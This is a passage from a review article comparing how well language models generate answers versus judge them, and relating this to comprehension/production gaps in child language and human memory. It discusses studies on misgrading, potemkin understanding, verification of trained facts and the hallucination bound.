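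GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern on one set of tasks, where it was often better at checking its text than at writing it. It had to write under strict rules, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft", "beach" and "math" in fixed positions, and then state whether its text obeyed them. West and colleagues suggest that precise rules are easy to check but hard to follow when writing. Davidson and colleagues found that models verified new facts before they could produce them. They argue that the paradox concerns a different class of task from theirs and need not have the same cause.

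### Misgrading answers to questions a model can solve

Trivia questions allow a more direct test, because a grader that knows the answer can compare it with the response. *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments from December 2023 in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 answered 905 questions, then graded each other's answers and those of Vicuna-13b, a smaller open model. The graders wrote their own marking rules and had no answer key. The researchers marked all the answers by hand.

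| | Own answers right | Verdicts right on GPT-3.5 | On GPT-4 | On PaLM-2 | On Vicuna-13b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.79 | – | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.88 | – | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 | – | 0.52 |
| Always giving the more common verdict | – | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

On average, GPT-3.5 graded answers correctly 62% of the time and GPT-4 80%, and both were less accurate at grading than at answering. PaLM-2 was more accurate at grading (70%) than at answering. Most of the shortfall comes from grading Vicuna's answers, which often included new questions or lists of options. GPT-4 marked one such list "incorrect" and a similar one "I don't know", so part of the problem was deciding how to grade messy replies.

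The baseline in the last row of the table comes from the share of right answers each model gave. It is approximate because Oh and colleagues left out unresolved verdicts. Only GPT-4 beat this baseline on all three sets of answers, and PaLM-2 didn't beat it on any. PaLM-2's apparent advantage as a grader is therefore due in large part to the high quality of the GPT models' answers.

Being able to solve a question helped models grade answers to it less than one would expect. On questions a grader had solved itself, its verdicts were right 77 to 79% of the time by the published counts (the paper's text gives 80 to 90%). GPT-3.5 accepted 68% of the wrong answers to such questions. GPT-4 accepted 20% of them, but also rejected 21% of the right ones. This is good evidence that these models did not reliably use the answers they could produce when judging.

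A further sign of the paradox reported by Oh and colleagues is less convincing. GPT-4 did not mark 7.7% of its own answers as correct, and for GPT-3.5 the figure was 18%. The GPT-3.5 figure includes 141 verdicts of "I don't know". That is more than 18% of its right answers, so the percentages seem to cover wrong answers too. Since 12% of GPT-4's answers were wrong, a perfect grader would have rejected more answers than GPT-4 did.

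Graders also accepted correct answers that they had failed to produce themselves. GPT-4 accepted 35 of 45 such answers from other models, and PaLM-2 accepted 296 of 332. Oh and colleagues treat this as a failure to grade according to what the model knows. The model could equally be recognising answers it cannot recall or, if it is a lenient grader, accepting whatever it reads.

### Correct definitions and failed applications

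Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, studied a related mismatch, between explaining a concept and using it. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts for which

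if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who gets the keystone questions right must have understood the concept. For example, someone who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will give a wrong definition and also write faulty haikus. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets every keystone question right but still misinterprets the concept elsewhere.

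Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that define a concept correctly can also use it. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to recognise instances of each concept, write an instance under constraints and edit an instance. The table gives the models' average failure rates on concepts they had defined correctly. For recognition, 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as guessing.

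| | Literary techniques | Game theory | Psychological biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising instances | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Writing an instance | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Editing an instance | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

The direction of the gap depends on the subject. Models wrote good examples of psychological biases but were poor at identifying them in Reddit posts, as the paradox would predict. In game theory, they were better at identifying instances than constructing them. The labels may partly explain this difference. A program can check a payoff matrix, but whether a Reddit post shows "naive cynicism" is a matter of opinion, so the researchers used the majority view of three psychologists. Production is also weaker in the paper's opening example, where GPT-4o explains an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, writes lines that don't rhyme, and then recognises that they don't.

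A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the study has no human baseline, and that students can memorise a definition without being able to apply it. This challenges the framework's central assumption that a correct definition proves understanding in people. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of the objection by simulating stricter keystones that also required several correct classifications. The models' performance on further questions improved only modestly. This makes it less likely that a definition was just a poor choice of keystone for models, but it can't show how people would do.

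The post also accuses the study of inflating its numbers by doubling the error rates. The doubling applies only to tasks where guessing gives 50%, and there it is equivalent to one minus the chance-corrected score. It does affect the comparison between tasks. Before doubling, models misclassified about 28% of instances and failed 40% of the writing tasks. (The post halves the writing and editing rates too, although Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled them.)

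### Models that reject their own examples

Models might misapply a concept because they interpret it wrongly but consistently, or because their interpretations conflict. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five valid and five invalid examples of each concept, then judge them in a separate query. On average, 11% of the verdicts contradicted what the model had set out to write. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and about 2% for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. Either the example or the verdict could be wrong when the two disagree, so this is evidence of inconsistency and not specifically of poor judgment.

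A broader test started from exam questions that a model had answered correctly. For each one, the model wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its answers. It also graded versions of the answers into which it had tried to insert a subtle error. In one case, Claude correctly answered that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then did not mark that answer correct. Across all models, 31% of the verdicts differed from the intended ones. The figure was 25% for DeepSeek-R1, which had been so consistent about its own examples, and 19% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3.

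This rate can either understate or overstate misunderstanding. Mancoridis and colleagues call it a lower bound because it misses wrong answers that the model accepts. But if a model tries to make an answer wrong and fails, its accurate verdict of "correct" counts against it, even though its failure was in following the instruction to make a mistake.

No known study has repeated West and colleagues' full design, including its human comparison, on language models from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer evidence on text is Mancoridis and Hitzig's tests on valid and invalid examples, where the chance-corrected scores average 0.78. The 2025 result of 11% mismatches corresponds to the same score. The exact match is a coincidence, since the concepts and prompts differed, but the results give no sign that newer models as a group had become more consistent about their own examples.

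## When models judge better than they produce

Many researchers expect a model to recognise right answers that it can't produce, which is the opposite of the generative AI paradox. Davidson and colleagues divide these gaps between recognising and producing into computational, factual and aesthetic classes.

A computational gap arises when a solution is hard to find but quick to check. For example, a puzzle might have nine variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "a is true or f is false". A solver may have to try many of the 2⁹ = 512 candidate solutions, while a checker only has to go through the list once. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve all large puzzles of this kind nearly as fast as it can check them (P ≠ NP). Plan arithmetic is a small example of this gap, and Alpaca-30B was far better at it as a validator than as a generator. Checking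 is no easier when it means redoing the work, as it does with 7+8=15.

In the factual class, a generator has to recall a fact, while a validator only has to recognise it. The validator has fewer options to choose from, and its task is also easier to learn. According to statistical learning theory, learning a boundary between right and wrong answers is generally easier than learning the full distribution of what people write.

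The gap between judging and producing is hardest to measure for aesthetic quality, because there are no correct answers to score against. A reader can recognise a great sonnet without being able to write one. Similarly, some language models rate a stronger model's text above their own but can't write anything as good.

### An early measurement

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI compared three abilities in the same models: generating an answer (G), discriminating good answers from flawed ones (D) and writing a critique that points out a flaw (C). They trained five models of different capability on all three at once. The main task was to summarize one aspect of a text. Four synthetic tasks with known answers included addition and true-or-false puzzles like the one above.

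They measured all three abilities by the quality of the answers each could deliver. G is the average quality of a single answer. D is the quality of the answer the discriminator picks from two that the model writes. For C, the model also critiques both answers, a person or a program judges how serious and valid the critiques are, and the answer with the milder critique is chosen. The GD gap is D minus G, and the CD gap is D minus C.

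The GD gap was positive except where a model could not do the task at all. But a positive gap shows only that the discriminator is better than a coin toss. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. Then 81% of its pairs of independent answers contain two right answers, and 18% contain one. If the discriminator finds the right answer in 60% of the mixed pairs, which is not much better than chance, accuracy still rises to 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.6 ≈ 92%.

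The CD gap was positive for summaries and the true-or-false puzzles, and negative for addition and reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the models may hold relevant knowledge they don't express in their critiques. For summaries, they also suggest a less interesting explanation, that the discriminator may have recognised particular human contributors' writing styles and learned whose summaries tended to have flaws, without finding any flaws.

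### Learning invented facts

The origin of a gap is hard to trace in an ordinary model because nobody knows how often a given fact appeared in its training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore invented 150 facts about politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten paraphrases of each fact and trained eight open models on these 1,500 sentences. They used two models from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion.

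The training data contained only statements. After each pass through the data, the researchers asked the models to name the cure for the disease and, separately, to judge whether Hoibalbali was the cure. They phrased each judgment question in two ways, "is this correct?" and "is this incorrect?", so that a model could not score well just by agreeing. They also asked whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, to catch models that had started to connect it with every disease.

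Verification improved before generation in all eight models. At some points in training, a model's verdicts were well above chance while it could produce almost none of the answers, so lucky guesses can't explain the gap. The gap usually closed with further training, although it persisted throughout in the smaller Phi-4 model. Its opening and closing couldn't be seen in the training loss, the usual measure of progress.

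Next, the researchers trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences based on Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined gradually and then levelled off. Part of the difference comes from scoring, because a model that has forgotten everything still gets half of its verdicts right by guessing. But guessing would not explain why verification levelled off higher in larger models and in models that had trained on the facts for longer.

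In the last phase, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one. The models began to produce the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked for verdicts, they confirmed both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. Accepting both answers can be consistent, as with the noble gases, because a disease can have two cures and no training sentence said that the old one had stopped working. For a fact with only one possible answer, such as who holds an office, accepting both would be an error.

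These results suggest that a model's judgment may depend on whether two names seem to belong together, which takes less learning than retrieving one name from the other. The malaria question doesn't rule this out, because it pairs an invented name with a real one. A model could answer that question correctly without being able to tell which of two invented drugs cures an invented disease.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

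Davidson and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in commercial models, using three kinds of facts from 2002 to 2024 that differ in how much people write about them. Closing values of the S&P 500 share index get the most coverage, scores of NBA basketball games get less, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers get very little. Models had to produce each fact, accept a correct version and reject a false one. The false index values were within 2% of the true ones, and the false basketball scores were off by up to 10 points.

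The models could neither produce nor verify facts that were poorly covered. With more coverage, they first became accurate at verifying the facts, and with still more, they were accurate at both. They reached this last stage for earlier years on share prices than on basketball scores, and never fully reached it on lottery numbers.

The average results are harder to interpret. The last column of the table shows a calculation from the published scores, based on the assumption that a model correctly verifies every fact it can produce and has a 50% chance of being right on the rest. If it can produce a share k of the facts, it will judge correctly in k + (1 − k)/2 of cases.

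| Model (low reasoning effort) | Right answers, % | Right verdicts, % | Right verdicts expected with guessing, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 73 | 72.5 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30 | 63 | 65 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0 | 39 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 83 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 82 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 67 | 68 |

For five of the six models, the assumption predicts the share of right verdicts to within two points. So on average, their apparent advantage as validators, between 18 and 33 points, is about what guessing would give them. GPT 5.4 Nano has the widest gap, 39 points, although its verdicts were less accurate than coin tosses. Davidson and colleagues correct for guessing in one of their measures, but not in these gaps. Their finding that smaller models have wider gaps is therefore weak evidence about ability, because a model that can produce fewer facts has to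 guess more often.

Averages can hide real gaps, though. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time, accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the false ones. Overall, 84% of its verdicts were right, compared with the 75% expected if it had guessed on the games whose scores it couldn't produce. Partial knowledge may explain the difference. A model that has learned only that the home team won narrowly can reject many false scores without being able to produce the exact one.

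More reasoning did not help the models produce more of these facts, but it changed their verdicts. Raising GPT 5.4 Mini's reasoning effort from low to medium increased the share of correct statements it accepted from 71% to 91%, but reduced the share of false ones it rejected from 54% to 43%.

A test using the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly US song chart, found traces of the multi-verse state on questions with only one right answer. Models had to reject songs that did not hold a given rank in a given week. They were worse at rejecting songs that held that rank in the previous or following week than at rejecting random songs from the top ten.

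Song and colleagues found no gap on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, with Qwen-2 models. Davidson and colleagues suggest that these facts were so well covered that the gap had already closed. The two groups also define the gap differently, so their results may not conflict.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

Much of the difficulty in producing a fact seems to lie in retrieving it from what the model has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk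 club?"

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without a reasoning step the frontier models could not recall 25 to 33% of them. The test for storage was less strict, since a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two prompts, but as known only if it answered all four questions correctly. Comparing the original questions with their reversed versions avoids this problem. Models did worse on the reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could pick it from a list. Since guessing helps equally in both directions, this is good evidence that seeing the answer makes a stored fact easier to use.

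Reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Davidson and colleagues compared two levels of reasoning. This difference may help explain the apparent conflict with the results on share prices and scores. A band's name is also easier to reach by reasoning than the closing value of a share index. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a model's internal states showed perfect knowledge of an answer that the model was very unlikely to generate even once in repeated attempts.

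### From errors in judging to errors in producing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a mathematical link between the two roles. They argue that producing valid text is in a sense harder than recognising it, because a generator implicitly has to decide of every possible response whether it is valid. Their theorem turns this into a minimum error rate for a base model, which is a model that has learned to predict text but has had no further training:

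err ≥ 2 × err_val − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model's response is wrong. For each prompt c, V_c is the set of valid responses and E_c the set of plausible but wrong ones. The fraction is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of plausible but wrong ones.

err_val is the error rate of a classifier that tests whether responses are valid. Half of the test cases are valid responses from the training distribution, and the other half are wrong responses picked at random. The classifier labels a response valid if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/min|E_c|. δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to responses above this threshold and the total that the training distribution gives them. The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors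 and that the prompts come from the same distribution in training and in use.

In the case of birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and "I don't know" is also valid, so the fraction is 2/364, or about 0.005. Suppose a model has learned the birthdays of 60% of people and, for everyone else, spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each of those dates gets a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It is therefore wrong about the true birthdays of the 40% and right about everything else. True birthdays make up half of the test, so err_val is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The model and the training distribution both give a total of 0.6 to responses above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 0.4 − 0.005, or about 39.5%. The model's actual error rate is 0.4 × 364/365, or about 39.9%.

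In this example the model errs twice as often when producing as when judging, but largely because half of the test consists of random wrong dates, which are easy to reject. The classifier also differs from the validators in the earlier experiments because it uses the model's generation probabilities instead of asking the model for a verdict. Suppose these probabilities separated valid from invalid responses perfectly. All of the training distribution would then lie above the threshold, along with a share 1 − err of the model's own responses, so δ would equal err. By this measure, a calibrated base model, with a δ of zero, can't separate valid from invalid responses perfectly and still produce errors. The theorem doesn't address whether asking the model directly would reveal knowledge that its generation probabilities don't show.

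Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after ordinary pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the model's predictions. Later training can make δ larger. For example, a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors but is badly calibrated. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, distinguishes one-off facts, which lead to unavoidable errors, from recurring patterns such as grammar, which do not. This fits the finding that a fact has to appear often in the training data before a model can produce it.

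### Speakers and listeners

Average scores don't show whether a model produces the right answer in the same cases that it judges correctly. To test this, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, compared how each of 14 models performed as a "speaker" (generator) and as a "listener" (validator) on the same items, using three tasks about appropriate language use.

The first task concerns false assumptions, as in the question "How old is the current king of France?". A good speaker objects that there is no such king, and a listener judges whether a reply accepts or rejects the assumption. The items were German questions about politics. Sieker and Zarrieß tested only three older models (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-8B and GPT-4o) because they took the speakers' replies from two earlier studies. On one dataset, GPT-4o rejected 38% of the false assumptions as a speaker and judged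 63% of the replies correctly as a listener. On the other, it scored 84% as a speaker and 78% as a listener. Mistral-7B scored 2% and 10% as a speaker and 33% and 38% as a listener, but guessing among the three permitted labels would give about 33%. Listeners also had an advantage, because their prompt stated the false assumption, while speakers had to detect it themselves.

In the second task, the speaker chooses between two words, such as "the" and "a", to complete a German sentence, and the listener judges whether a completed sentence is appropriate. For example, "the sun" is normal but "a sun" is odd, because there is only one sun. This is the fairest comparison of the three tasks because both roles have two options. In the third task, the speaker fills in a color so that a conclusion follows from some premises, and the listener judges whether a stated conclusion follows.

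To relate the roles item by item, Sieker and Zarrieß calculate a conditional difference:

Δ = P(speaker right | listener right) − P(speaker right | listener wrong)

If a model answers correctly whenever it judges correctly, and never otherwise, Δ is 100 percentage points. A value of zero means that whether it judges correctly doesn't predict whether it answers correctly.

| | Word choice: speaker, % | Listener, % | Δ | Deduction: speaker, % | Listener, % | Δ |
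|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60 | 96 | −30.0 | 48 | 56 | −54.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 78 | 100 | – | 57 | 54 | −38.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49 | 20 | −10.1 | 28 | 53 | −46.6 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 28 | 99 | −72.4 | 2 | 36 | 2.3 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 78 | 97 | −7.8 | 23 | 49 | −41.7 |
| LLaMA-8B | 45 | 32 | −5.8 | 3 | 51 | 3.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 62 | 100 | – | 0 | 0 | – |
| Qwen-3-14B | 42 | 98 | −7.7 | 0 | 54 | 0.0 |
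| Phi-4-14B | 75 | 92 | −21.8 | 48 | 45 | 94.9 |
| M-Prometheus-14B | 64 | 80 | −35.4 | 44 | 43 | 98.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 82 | 0.0 | 32 | 5 | 59.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67 | 92 | −35.6 | 50 | 47 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97 | 99 | −2.8 | 69 | 41 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 86 | 0.0 | 100 | 100 | – |

On the first task, Δ on the two datasets was 94.1 and 56.0 for GPT-4o, 12.2 and 0.2 for Mistral-7B, and −16.4 and −17.2 for LLaMA-8B.

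Ten of the 14 models were better at judging word choice than at choosing words themselves. The gap came mainly from sentences that required "the", where many models tended to write "a" but recognised that it was inappropriate when they read it. Where "a" was correct, the gap largely disappeared. So these models could apply the rule when judging, but a tendency to write "a" seems to have overridden it when they wrote. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose every word correctly and made mistakes only when judging.

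Sieker and Zarrieß suggest that the negative values of Δ on word choice may mean that recognising errors interferes with avoiding them. A mixture of two kinds of items could produce the same values without any interference. For example, a test might have 100 sentences that need "the", where the speaker is right 40 times and the listener always, and 100 that need "a", where the speaker is always right and the listener 80 times. The speaker is then right in 120 of the 180 cases where the listener is right (67%) and in all 20 where the listener is wrong (100%). This gives a Δ of −33 points, close to GPT-4o's −35.6, even though neither kind of sentence shows a negative relationship on its own. Some of the values also rest on few items. OLMo-2-13B was wrong as a listener only about once in a hundred cases, so its Δ of −72.4 depends on a handful of mistakes.

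The deduction results provide little evidence that models judge better than they produce. Listeners could score 50% by guessing, whereas speakers had to come up with a color themselves, and only GPT-5 did much better than 50% as a listener. Formatting also affected the scores. Qwen-3-14B's listener advantage of 54 points arose because none of its answers as a speaker were in a readable format, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5% as a listener because only 5% of its verdicts were readable. The large positive values of Δ are also hard to interpret. Phi-4 was right as a speaker in every case where it was right as a listener, and in only 5% of the others, although its verdicts overall were no better than guesses. Such a clean split probably reflects a difference between types of items rather than a shared ability to reason.

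## Human gaps between understanding and production

The terms "speaker" and "listener" come from research on people, whose abilities to produce and understand language also develop unevenly. Children usually understand more than they can say, but they can produce some kinds of sentence before they can understand them.

### Understanding before speaking

Bornstein and Hendricks (2012), cited by Sieker and Zarrieß, used survey data on 101,250 children aged two to nine in sixteen developing countries. Comprehension was slightly ahead of production, and both levelled off at about age five. The correlation between the two was positive but only small to medium on average, so a child's level in one did not predict the other well. The correlation may be weak partly because the survey measured both abilities coarsely.

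The psychology wiki on Fandom retells a case that Berko and Brown reported in 1960. A boy called his inflatable plastic fish a "fis", but when adults asked him "Is this your fis?", he rejected the word. He could evidently hear the difference between "s" and "sh" in an adult's speech, although he did not make it in his own. Like a model with generator–validator inconsistency, he judged a word that he produced himself to be wrong.

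Adults, too, find words easier to understand than to produce. D'Souza, D'Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Comprehension–Production Vocabulary Gap Through Neural Networks and Cross‐Syndrome Evidence*, attribute this to competition between words. A child who hears "dog" has to connect one sound with many kinds of dog, but to name a golden retriever, the child has to choose "dog" over "animal", "puppy", "pet" and "doggy". Tests widen the gap, because a comprehension test usually offers a few pictures to choose from, while a naming test requires a choice from the whole vocabulary. Validator queries likewise offer a few answers to choose from, while generator queries do not.

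The scoring of such studies can also create a gap. D'Souza and colleagues used a questionnaire in which parents marked which of 418 words their child understood and produced. A word counted as produced only if the child also understood it, so production scores could never exceed comprehension scores. This matters for Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which language is often strong relative to other abilities. Some parents had told earlier researchers that their children said many words without understanding them, which the questionnaire could not record.

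Even so, the gap was smaller than usual in children with Williams syndrome. Of 67 such children, 47 produced more words than expected for their level of comprehension, based on data from 1,210 typically developing children. Only 9 of 27 children with Down syndrome did so. D'Souza and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a small neural network by impairing the part that processed images. They had chosen the unimpaired network's settings to produce the normal gap, so the simulation illustrates a possible cause without confirming it.

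### One grammar with two results

Smolensky (1996), in *On the Comprehension/Production Dilemma in Child Language*, argued that neither separate grammars for listening and speaking nor poor control of the tongue explains why a child who understands "cat" might say "ta". A child who says "puggle" for "puddle" but "puddle" for "puzzle" can pronounce "puddle", so poor control of the tongue does not explain why the child says "puggle".

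Smolensky's alternative uses Optimality Theory, which treats a grammar as a ranking of constraints that can conflict. The best candidate does better than the others on the highest-ranked constraint where they differ. He assumes young children rank simplicity constraints, such as "no consonant at the end of a syllable", above faithfulness, which requires the pronunciation to match the word stored in memory. Three candidates are enough to show the effect, and the third is an invented word that a careless speaker might shorten to "cat".

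| Stored word | Pronunciation | Breaks simplicity constraints | Breaks faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | ta | No | Yes |
| cat | cat | Yes | No |
| skatti | cat | Yes | Yes |

A child who wants to say "cat" starts from the stored word and chooses among possible pronunciations. The child says "ta" because simplicity outranks faithfulness. When the child hears "cat", the pronunciation is fixed and the choice is among stored words. This rules out "ta", and the two remaining candidates break the same simplicity constraints because both are pronounced "cat". The child therefore chooses between them by faithfulness and correctly identifies the word as "cat".

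If H(s) stands for how well a candidate s satisfies the ranked constraints, the two functions for a stored word w and a heard form o are

production(w) = the s with the highest H(s) among candidates whose stored word is w

comprehension(o) = the s with the highest H(s) among candidates whose pronunciation is o

H is the same in both lines. Smolensky also gives an example from syntax. A child says "who do you think who the cat chased" but can still analyse the adult version, which lacks the second "who".

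In this account, comprehension also helps the child learn. The child compares their analysis of the adult's "cat" with the "ta" that their current grammar would produce, and ranks the constraints that favored "ta" lower. After enough corrections, faithfulness outranks simplicity and the child says "cat".

Reiss and Hale, who replied directly to Smolensky in *The Comprehension/Production Dilemma in Child Language*, put the difficulty outside the grammar. *Phonology-semantics interaction in OT, and its acquisition*, by Boersma, summarises the view they published in 1998. They hold that the child's grammar must already yield "cat", because the child could not otherwise match the adult's word to the stored one, and that the body then turns "cat" into "ta". This resembles the idea that a model holds a correct judgment that does not govern its output. In Smolensky's account, the grammar itself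 yields "ta", so the child's behavior with this one word fits both accounts.

A language model also chooses among different options in its two roles. It chooses among whole answers when it generates, and among little besides "yes" and "no" when it validates. Smolensky's example shows that a gap between producing and judging does not prove that there are two separate bodies of knowledge, though it does not show that models work like his grammar.

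### Speaking before understanding

The same theory predicts the opposite gap for some sentences. Cannizzaro and Hendriks (2020), in *Production Before Comprehension in the Emergence of Transitive Constructions*, tested it with Dutch sentences such as "the car is pushing the cow". One constraint puts the subject before the object, and another prefers a living subject. A child who ranks the second constraint higher will take the sentence to mean that the cow is pushing the car. When speaking, the child already knows who is pushing whom, so only the word-order constraint matters, and the child puts the words in the right order.

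Fifteen two-year-olds, 17 three-year-olds and 41 adults took part. In the comprehension test, they heard a sentence and chose between two animated pictures, one of which showed the roles reversed. In the production test, the children described a picture to a puppet that had its eyes closed. Both tests used the same 16 sentences about animals and vehicles.

| | Right picture chosen, % | Right word order produced, % |
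|---|---|---|
| Two-year-olds | 54 | 81 |
| Three-year-olds | 70 | 92 |
| Adults | 97 | 100 |

The difference can't be explained by one task being easier to guess, because a child who put the two nouns in random order would also be right about half the time. However, the 81% figure is shaky because only five of the two-year-olds produced enough usable sentences, so the evidence comes mainly from the three-year-olds. Having just heard sentences of the same form with the same verb may also have helped them with production.

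The results only partly support the theory's explanation. As predicted, children understood sentences better when the subject was an animal and the object a vehicle. But they also produced the right order more often when the subject was an animal, although under the theory the preference for living subjects should not affect production.

Bates and colleagues objected in 1995 that earlier experiments of this kind had made comprehension too hard. In one of them, by Chapman and Miller (1975), children under three had to act out sentences with toys. They acted out sentences like "The boat is pulling the girl" correctly only about half the time, but used the right order in over 80% of their own sentences. Cannizzaro and Hendriks therefore added a test in which children only had to look at the pictures. In the three seconds after hearing the subject, the children never spent more than 60% of the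 time looking at the right picture, compared with nearly 80% for adults. The comparison is imperfect because the adults were choosing a picture while the researchers tracked their eyes, and the older children may have been bored by only having to look.

The size of the gap depends on the test. In an earlier experiment by Cannizzaro that used the same sentences but toys instead of pictures, three-year-olds scored 92% for comprehension and 100% for production. The gap was 8 points, compared with 22 in the picture test, even though researchers generally consider acting out a sentence harder than pointing to a picture. Some of the difference may come from testing different children.

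Children's comprehension of pronouns also seems to lag behind their production. In "the bear is washing him", a child may take "him" to mean the bear itself. According to *A closer look at pronoun comprehension*, four-year-olds use pronouns appropriately, but several studies found that children as old as seven interpreted them no better than chance. However, *Preschoolers' comprehension of pronouns and reflexives* reports eye-tracking evidence that Dutch three- and four-year-olds were beginning to understand pronouns correctly, an ability that more demanding tests can hide.

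Children produce a fairly long list of forms correctly before they understand them. *Asymmetries in the acquisition of subject-verb agreement in Dutch* (2014) notes that children across languages use singular and plural verb forms correctly in spontaneous speech but do not understand the distinction before age five. A review, *The Development of Temporal Concepts*, adds words whose meaning depends on the speaker's position, and the use of "some" to imply "not all", though it describes comprehension before production as the typical order. Adults can show a slight version of the same gap. Those in the Dutch experiment never produced the wrong word order, but they misunderstood 21 of 655 sentences.

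### Recalling a word without recognising it

Davidson and colleagues compare the gap in models to human memory, where recognising something is usually easier than recalling it. Tulving and Thomson (1973) found an exception. In experiments of this type, people study pairs of words such as "glue" and "chair" and try to remember the second. Later they list words related to a new cue, such as "table", and often include "chair". Many then fail to recognise it as a word they studied, yet recall it when they see "glue".

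The original cue seems to give access to a memory that the word alone does not. People often fail to recognise ordinary surnames they can recall, such as Cooper, but this happened with just 1.4% of the recallable names that bring only one person to mind, such as Kierkegaard. One explanation is that someone who studied one Cooper may think of another during the recognition test.

These experiments show that people do not always recognise what they can recall. The parallel with the tests on models is loose, because the experiments tested memory of an event. The participants knew what a chair was but failed to recognise that "chair" had appeared on a list. A model that rejects a true statement about Paris gets a fact wrong.

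### Judging one's own words and arguments

People also monitor their own speech, and often stop mid-sentence to correct a wrong word. The psycholinguist Willem Levelt proposed that they catch such errors with the same system they use to understand others. If so, it is puzzling that the boy with the plastic fish objected to "fis" from an adult but not from himself. Perhaps he compared the adult's word with "fish", but heard his own as the word he had meant to say.

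Adults can be similarly lenient toward their own reasoning. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) had people solve reasoning problems and write an argument for each answer, then evaluate other people's arguments about the same problems. In one trial, the researchers presented the participant's own argument as someone else's. Among participants who believed this, 56% in the first experiment and 58% in the second rejected their own argument.

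Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* reports that about half of the participants noticed the trick and that the researchers excluded them from the percentages. Those excluded tended to have done well on the logic problems. A little over a quarter of all participants, then, demonstrably rejected their own argument. Some of them may have paid little attention to the problem either time, and some may have changed their minds. The result is good evidence that people can reject their own arguments, but a poor estimate of how often people in general would.

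### Conditions for a fair comparison

People therefore don't always understand what they can produce. This evidence doesn't refute the narrower claim in *The Generative AI Paradox* that people nearly always need understanding to produce expert work, because a three-year-old describing a cow and a car is not doing expert work. But it does mean that researchers have to measure the human gap on the task in question rather than assume its size or direction.

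For a fair test, the same people should take both roles on the same items, as the children in the Dutch experiment did. If different people write and judge, the results can show how well each group performed, but not whether the people who wrote good answers also judged well. People and models should also answer in the same format, because pointing to one of two pictures and explaining a sentence in one's own words are different tests of comprehension.

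Time limits for writing and judging have to match too. Someone who has an hour to write and ten seconds to judge will look like a poor judge. A model is at a similar disadvantage if it can reason at length before answering but has to give its verdict in one word.

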